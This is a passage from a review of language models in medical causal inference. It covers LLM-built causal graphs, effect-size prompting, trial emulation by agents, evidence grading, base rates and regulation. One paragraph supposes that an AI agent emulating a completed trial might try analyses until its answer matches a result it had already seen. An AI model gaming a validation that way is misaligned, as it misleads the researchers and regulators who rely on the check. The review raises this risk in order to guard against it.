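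The method estimates the effect of a policy change by reconstructing each hospital stay as it might have gone under the new policy. Events that the change can't affect keep their real times. An expert, or a model used in place of one, supplies new waiting times for the events that the change targets. A model informed by other patients' records then predicts the waiting times for the events that follow. The average difference between the real and reconstructed stays is the estimated time saved.

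Vossler and colleagues had GPT-5-mini draw the graphs in five steps, starting with free reasoning about the patient's stay and ending with a structured list of events and arrows, with supporting quotes from the chart. The 1,531 graphs averaged 14 events and 21 arrows, and the whole experiment cost $490. For one stroke patient, a heart ultrasound ordered at hour 8 was not done until hour 72. Moving it about two days earlier shortened the estimated stay by 42 hours.

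Drawing a separate graph for each patient is useful when the order of care varies. In a simulation, half the patients needed a CT report before their MRI report and half needed the reverse. Estimates of the time saved were off by up to 14 hours with one graph for everyone, and by less than 3 hours with the right graph for each patient. However, the synthetic notes included a summary of each patient's true graph, which real charts don't have.

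Five experts then checked GPT-5-mini's graphs for 24 cases, 12 for each of two proposed changes:

| | Earlier discharge planning | Faster scans |
|---|---|---|
| Model's arrows that the experts accepted | 92% | 94% |
| Experts' arrows that the model had drawn | 80% | 86% |
| Events the experts considered targets that the model had also marked | 89% | 96% |

All five experts co-wrote the paper. They also corrected the model's graphs instead of drawing their own, which makes agreement more likely. Their corrections left the estimated time saved unchanged in 19 of the 24 cases. For faster scans, the average difference was 8.1 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 24.2. This interval suggests that a single patient, whose estimate changed by about four days, accounts for the whole difference. One wrong arrow can therefore greatly change an individual estimate, even when agreement on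 arrows is above 90%.

The predicted waiting times are a bigger concern. GPT-5 did better than the other methods the researchers tried, but its predictions were off by 24 hours on average, when the average wait was only 28 hours. These errors may not cancel out over many patients, because the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict the most likely wait. Many waits are short and a few are very long, so the most likely wait is usually shorter than the average. Because the method compares real stays with stays built partly from predictions, predictions that are too short would make even a useless policy change appear to save time. Rebuilding the stays without any policy change would show how large this error is.

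The top-ranked change was a system for speeding up slow responses from specialists, which the method estimated would save 18.9 hours per hospital stay. Faster scans came second at 15.6 hours, and earlier discharge planning came third. Four clinicians ranked the same three changes from experience. Three put specialist responses above scans, and two gave the same order as the method. This is weak support, because if four people ranked three items at random, at least two would match the method's order about 13% of the time. The clinicians found the individual timelines useful, but thought the model overestimated how often a social worker could resolve a problem early. The estimates also assume that speeding up one patient's scan never delays another's. The best check would be to introduce one of the changes and measure how much time it saves.

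### Asking for the size of an effect

Some researchers have removed the data altogether and asked models for the numbers. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, gave four models seven ready-made causal graphs and asked for an equation for each variable. For a variable Y with two causes, the equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂

where β₁ is the change in Y when X₁ rises by one unit and X₂ stays the same. The reference values came from published networks whose coefficients earlier researchers had estimated from data. One graph covered chemicals linked to muscle wasting in cancer, and most of the others had nothing to do with medicine.

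The main score measures how far a model's coefficients are from the reference after rescaling both sets to the same overall length. If the true coefficients are 3 and 4, an answer of 4 and 3 scores 0.28, but an answer of 30 and 40 scores zero, the same as a perfect answer. The score therefore measures how well a model estimates the relative sizes of effects but not their actual sizes, which a doctor would need to weigh a drug's benefit against its side effects.

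Even by this lenient measure, the results were mixed. GPT-5.4 came within 0.11 on a graph about food security, but on the muscle-wasting graph the four models' distances ranged from 0.98 to 1.35. The three larger models gave different answers when the researchers repeated a question, even with the randomness setting at zero. Adding a false arrow to a graph of household spending made most models less accurate, but GPT-5.4's distance fell, which is hard to explain. Changing the units of the muscle-wasting variables, which should only rescale the coefficients, sometimes improved the scores.

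The researchers turned off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning to control its randomness, and the model might have done better with reasoning on. The reference values are also uncertain, because coefficients estimated from observational data can be read as causal effects only to the extent that the causal graph behind them is correct. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using models in this way for clinical decisions.

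### Emulating trials on health records

In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run and apply it to existing health records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists what the protocol must specify, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare, how long follow-up lasts and what counts as the outcome. The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. If patients start a treatment on day 5 but the analyst counts their follow-up from admission, the treated group can't include anyone who died in the first four days, so the treatment will look better than it is.

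Turning a protocol into a working program takes specialist skill, which models could supply. In *From study design to executable code*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had eight models read descriptions of 30 published emulations and fill in a standard specification covering the study period, follow-up window, adjustment method and outcome model. Fixed rules then converted the specification into code. On the main analyses of 15 studies that had not used the team's software standard, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 95% of the specification items right, and the weakest model got 82%. The follow-up window was the hardest item, and two models got it right in only eight of the 15 studies. The models were transcribing decisions that researchers had already made, and the specification did not include the choice of confounders.

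*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is about finding the right patients in a complicated hospital database. The system gives an AI agent local instructions at the step where it needs them, such as whether a study should use doctors' prescriptions or the doses that patients received. In three complex synthetic databases, after the researchers had clarified one requirement, the agent produced all five required outputs correctly in 137 of 144 runs. An agent that had to search for the same instructions succeeded in 87 runs, and an agent without them succeeded in none.

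Programs that run without errors can still be wrong. In the largest of these databases, an adapted version of HealthFlow, an earlier system, ran successfully in 41 of 48 attempts but gave fully correct results in only one. In 23 of the attempts it selected no patients, which an analyst would notice. A program that counted prescriptions as doses received would be harder to catch, because it would return a plausible group of patients.

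Kim and colleagues scored the specifications and Li and colleagues scored the selection of patients, so neither result shows how closely a model-run emulation would agree with a real trial. *ProCARE* (2026) describes another system for automating studies of health records and reports improvements in whether the code runs, how good the code is, and whether readers can trace the claims to evidence. An analysis with all of these useful qualities could still be badly confounded.

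Conventional emulations give an idea of the agreement to expect. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 emulated results with those of the corresponding trials:

| | All 106 pairs | 62 pairs with closely matched designs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two effects | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% |

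If every emulation measured the same effect as its trial, about 95% of the differences would be small enough to be due to chance. Small studies also meet this standard more easily because their margins of error are wide. On average, the emulated effects were almost the same size as the trial effects, but this average combined errors in opposite directions. Emulations tended to underestimate effects on blood clots and overestimate effects on respiratory outcomes. Agreement was worse when the patients differed from those in the trial or when the records captured the outcome poorly. A model that followed every protocol perfectly would have the same problems because it would use the same records.

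Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, propose that AI agents measure this disagreement and correct for it. The agents would first emulate a completed trial, then use the error to adjust an emulation of a new use for the drug. In a simple version, suppose the trial found a risk ratio of 0.80 and the emulation gave 0.88, which is 1.1 times as high. If the emulation for the new use gave 0.77, the adjusted ratio would be 0.77/1.1 = 0.70. The proposal is conceptual and has no results yet. It depends on the error being similar in both emulations. That may not hold when the outcome changes, since Wang and colleagues found opposite errors for blood clots and respiratory outcomes.

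An AI agent emulating a completed trial may have been exposed to the trial's result, as the models that read Reddit posts may have been. It could then try different reasonable analyses until one matches that result. Researchers could rule this out by having the agent emulate trials that are still running and publishing its estimates before the trials' results are released.

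## What an inferred causal claim needs before it guides treatment

Even a perfectly executed trial emulation is an observational study, so it carries less weight in medicine than a randomised trial. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to judge how certain they can be about a treatment's effect. GRADE has no level for a claim that comes only from a language model. Such a claim can still affect patients if a researcher uses it to draw a causal graph or choose an experiment, or if a doctor asks a model about a treatment, and some of these uses are much riskier than others.

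### How medicine grades evidence

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to residual confounding, meaning that the groups may still differ in ways that affect the outcome after the analyst has adjusted for every recorded variable. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, even the severity-adjusted result would start at low, because the table doesn't show whether another confounder remains.

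Evidence from trials loses certainty if, for example, many outcomes are missing. Evidence from observational studies can gain certainty if the effect is large or grows with the dose. A study may not need a control group if the harm rarely occurs without the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues cite records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel within 30 days. These events are so rare without the procedure that the study provides high-certainty evidence. A study of muscle pain after starting a new drug would need a control group, because many people who take no drug have muscle pain too.

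Grading also takes judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that required one, two and three serious faults, respectively, to rate a study at high risk of bias. They doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

A causal claim that a model recalls from its training text adds no evidence for a panel to grade. If the claim leads a researcher to a trial, the panel grades the trial. If a model draws the causal graph for an observational study, the study still starts at low certainty, and a confounder missing from the graph could reduce it to very low. Agreement between several models shouldn't raise the rating, since they may have learned the claim from the same papers.

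### Why a good test score is not enough

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 candidate drug effects, of which 50 are real. Its sensitivity, the share of real effects that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of false ones that it rejects, is 90%. The results would be:

| | Real effects | False effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

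Only 40 of the 135 flagged effects, or 30%, are real. If the same model were tested on 500 real effects and 500 false ones, it would flag 400 of the real effects and 50 of the false ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. The share is lower in practice because far more of the candidate effects are false, even though the model's error rates are the same.

The calculation is easier to adapt to other cases in terms of odds:

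odds that a flagged effect is real = odds beforehand × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the odds before a flag are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and the multiplier is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds after a flag are therefore 8 to 19, which is again 30%. If pharmacologists had already narrowed the candidates so that 200 of the 1,000 were real, 67% of the flags would be right. With only 10 real effects, about 7% would be. In a real search, nobody knows how many of the candidates are real, so the test score alone is not enough to calculate this percentage.

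With 50 real effects and the same sensitivity, nine in ten flagged effects would be real only if the model flagged no more than about four of the 950 false ones, which is a specificity of about 99.5%. A second check that was as accurate as the first but made its mistakes independently would keep 32 of the 40 real effects and about 10 of the 95 false ones, raising the share that are real from 30% to 77%. A second language model trained on much the same text may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it repeated all of them, the share would stay at 30%.

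### What an error costs and what would catch it

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens next:

| Use of the model | Cost of a wrong claim | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting variables for a researcher's graph | Wasted time, or bias if nobody rejects the suggestion | Finding the source of each suggestion and when the variable was measured |
| Ranking hypotheses for experiments | A failed experiment | The experiment |
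| Choosing confounders for a study | A wrong estimate that may reach a guideline | Testing the graph against the data, then comparing the result with a trial |
| Advising on one patient's treatment | Harm, possibly permanent | Graded evidence from similar patients, before treatment starts |

A laboratory could make good use of the model in the example. Testing all 135 flagged effects would find 40 real ones, whereas testing 135 candidates at random would find about seven. The main loss is the 10 real effects that the model missed. Testing some unflagged candidates would help the laboratory estimate how many it was missing.

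Suggesting a graph is also a fairly safe use, as long as the researcher treats the result as a suggestion. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) compared graphs from GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 with reference graphs, including one that experts had drawn for pregnancy complications. The models found more of the true relations than a purely statistical search did, but also added more false ones. The paper also scored the graphs by structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph would lead an analyst to the wrong causal effect. Unlike F1, this measure penalises an error only if it changes a conclusion. The paper's own method, CLARA, scored best on this measure with both models, ahead of taking a model's first answer.

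Errors in choosing confounders are harder to catch, because a biased estimate looks like a correct one. Some can still be detected in the data. In the first section, the graph with no arrow from severity to treatment implies that the two are independent. Doctors had treated 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill, so a simple test of independence would have exposed the missing arrow.

No such test is possible if severity is missing from both the graph and the data. The analyst can still ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. The E-value answers this for a risk ratio (RR) above 1:

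E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The unadjusted death rates of 34% and 26% give a risk ratio of 1.31 and an E-value of 1.94. To explain away the apparent harm, a confounder would need strong enough associations with both treatment and death, such as a risk ratio of 1.94 for each. Severe illness exceeds this, since it was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 to 4. But the E-value can't show whether such a confounder exists, so someone who knows how doctors choose the treatment must judge that.

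Treatment advice for an individual patient is the hardest to check afterwards, because nobody can observe how the patient would have done without the treatment. The check therefore has to come before treatment, and it consists of finding the evidence for the causal claim, grading that evidence and deciding whether it applies to the patient.

In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) similarly sort uses into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, how reversible the decision is and how much independent judgement it requires. The first tier includes drafting discharge summaries, and the second includes summarising guidelines for a doctor who then decides. The third covers drug doses, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions, and they oppose using the models for these outside controlled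 research or closely supervised pilots.

The six authors agreed on these tiers by discussion and have not tested them. Their literature search ended in January 2025. They argue that the tier should depend on the consequences of an error, however sophisticated the model. A wrong dose does the same harm whichever model suggested it, but some models are less likely to suggest one, so strong trial results for a newer model would be a reason to reconsider. The framework also places research tasks such as summarising literature in the lowest tier. That may be too lenient if the summary determines which confounders a study adjusts for, since an error could affect every patient treated under the resulting guideline.

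### Graphs drawn by health researchers

Comparing a model's choice of confounders with a perfect causal graph would be unfair, because no research team has one. *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies* (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues) examined 623 studies from leading medical and epidemiological journals in 2003, 2013 and 2023. In 45%, the researchers adjusted for a list of confounders without justifying it. Another 19% used statistical criteria, which can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Only 7% used a causal model, though the share rose from zero in 2003 to 23% in 2023.

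Researchers who use causal graphs often report little about them. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health studies published between 1999 and 2017, of which 62% made a graph available. The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Since 12 variables form 66 pairs, such a graph has 37 pairs with no arrow, each representing a claim that neither variable directly affects the other. None of the 234 studies reported testing its graph against the data. Tennant and colleagues advise researchers to start by assuming an arrow between every two variables and justify each one they remove.

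More recent work in the most prestigious journals has similar problems. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, found 72 usable graphs in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*:

| Feature | Graphs |
|---|---|
| Researchers stated that they drew it when designing the study | 26 of 72 (36%) |
| They cited published evidence for the arrows | 11 of 72 (15%) |
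| They gave no basis for the arrows | 50 of 72 (about 70%) |
| Their analysis departed from the adjustments the graph implied | 39 of 72 (54%) |

Some departures were unavoidable, since 15 of the 19 analyses that left out a confounder shown in the graph did so because of missing data. But 23 analyses adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to include. Deng and Du did not examine whether the departures changed the results.

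*Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* reviewed 19 studies of surgical patients and compared their graphs with a published protocol for building graphs from the literature. None of the studies showed evidence of following the protocol's mapping stage. These reviews assessed how openly and consistently researchers used their graphs, but not how many arrows were correct, so they provide no human F1 score to compare with a model's.

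### How experts settle on one graph

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a workshop on whether online consultations with family doctors change how much patients use hospitals. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, researchers, health service managers and industry representatives. In small groups, they first proposed outcomes and influences on who uses online consultations, then refined a causal graph for one outcome. The organisers separately drew a graph from published studies, invited comments on it and merged the two graphs.

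Both graphs included seven confounders, such as age and income. The organisers' graph had six others, including the patient's reason for making contact, and the participants' graph had two others, the patient's digital literacy and level of English. The final graph included all 15, so if that list is right, the literature alone would have supplied 13 and the workshop alone nine.

Time ran out before the group could discuss the literature-based graph, and few participants replied when the organisers emailed it to them. Merging the lists kept the variables that participants disagreed about, which reduces the risk of missing a confounder but may include variables that nobody should adjust for. The five experts on the Alzheimer's graph also disagreed, but they kept only the arrows that at least two of them supported. If a group cannot agree, Rodrigues and colleagues recommend keeping several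 graphs and checking whether the estimated effect changes from one to another.

Other teams have adapted the process. *Building causal models in pain research* started with separate graphs from published studies, researchers and people with chronic pain. *International Delphi consensus on acute kidney injury* surveyed 49 specialists in rounds, revised the statements in response to their comments, and used simplified causal graphs to map the relations between variables. Such agreement is useful, but experts may share an error if they have read the same flawed papers.

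### The case for using a fallible model

Even an unreliable model can improve on an unexplained list of confounders. *CausalKnowledgeTrace*, a paper on building causal graphs from biomedical literature, points out that experts may overlook confounders documented in neighbouring fields and that nobody can keep up with the roughly 1.5 million articles added to PubMed each year. A model can suggest candidate confounders in minutes. If one had suggested digital literacy to the team studying online consultations, they could have judged the idea on its merits, wherever the model had learned it.

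Models and people also seem to make different mistakes. Tennant and colleagues found that researchers' graphs often leave out plausible arrows, while the pregnancy study found that models add too many. *InsightFlow* (2026) found a milder form of this in causal graphs of 46 therapy sessions. The model's graphs scored 0.38 to 0.46 for overall structural similarity to human graphs, within the range of 0.37 to 0.53 between the human annotators. But the model's graphs averaged 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators. Some of the extra triangles may come from drawing a direct arrow alongside an indirect path. The similarity scores don't show that the model was right, because two graphs can have a similar structure but share few arrows.

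A model that suggests too many arrows for a causal diagram could help a researcher who tends to leave them out, because an extra arrow usually does less damage than a missing one. This no longer holds if the model gets the order of events wrong and presents a mediator as a confounder.

If many researchers rely on the same model to choose confounders, their studies could agree because they all omitted the same one. Teams that choose badly on their own make different mistakes, and their conflicting results may alert readers to a problem. A researcher could also use a model to produce a convincing justification for whichever adjustments gave the desired result. Publishing the causal graph before analysing the data would prevent this, but few researchers report even drawing one at the design stage.

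### What regulators require

US law exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, including heart tracings and gene sequences. It must use medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and give recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

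A tool that displays the trial behind each recommendation could meet the last condition. This would be harder for a model that recalls a causal claim from its training text, because there is no recorded source for a doctor to review. If the model writes an explanation afterwards, it may not give the real basis for the claim. Llama 3.3, for example, cited HIV guidelines that it could not open. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, so it would not apply to a chatbot that advised them directly.

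The FDA's January guidance relaxed one of the agency's earlier positions. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions remains regulated. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". This could matter for causal claims, because if a model wrongly concludes that one of two drugs is harmful, the other will seem to be the only appropriate choice.

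Rules specifically for generative AI are still at an early stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's approach rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants refinements. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

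Separate guidance covers drug companies that use AI to produce evidence for regulators. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is still described as a draft on the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The draft sets out seven steps for establishing whether a model is credible enough for a particular purpose. According to a summary by DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, the amount of evidence required depends on how much the model contributes to a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model whose output was the main evidence that a drug is safe would therefore need more evidence of its credibility than one that suggested confounders for an epidemiologist to review.

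In January 2026, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that they include matching safeguards to risk throughout a product's life. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Letting a doctor review the basis for the software's advice does not lower its class.

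Britain is planning a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare. In September, the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, published an independent commission's recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed on 6 October. The government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), but it still has to turn them into rules.

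### Whether doctors notice wrong explanations

A randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, gives reason to doubt the assumption behind the American exemption, that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of sudden breathing failure in hospital patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. When clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

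That study was about diagnosis, and its explanations were highlighted images rather than written causal arguments. A doctor might find a fluent paragraph on why a drug caused kidney failure easier to challenge, because she can compare each step with what she knows, or she might find it more persuasive. In the study of HIV cases, nearly all the specialists gave the overconfident answer about atorvastatin a high rating, which is a small reason for caution.

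Checking a large graph is also tedious, even for people who know the method. When Tennant and colleagues first extracted data from 144 published graphs, they miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of them (39%), and errors were more common in larger graphs. Judging whether each arrow is correct is much harder than counting arrows.

In the example of 1,000 drug effects, a reviewer would have to reject 91 of the 95 false effects and keep all 40 real ones for nine in ten of the remaining effects to be real. Better tools may help with part of this work. In the San Francisco hospital study, a screen showed reviewers each graph with the model's reasoning and the patient's original timeline. They could see whether a scan came before a discharge decision, but they could not see a cause that nobody had recorded.
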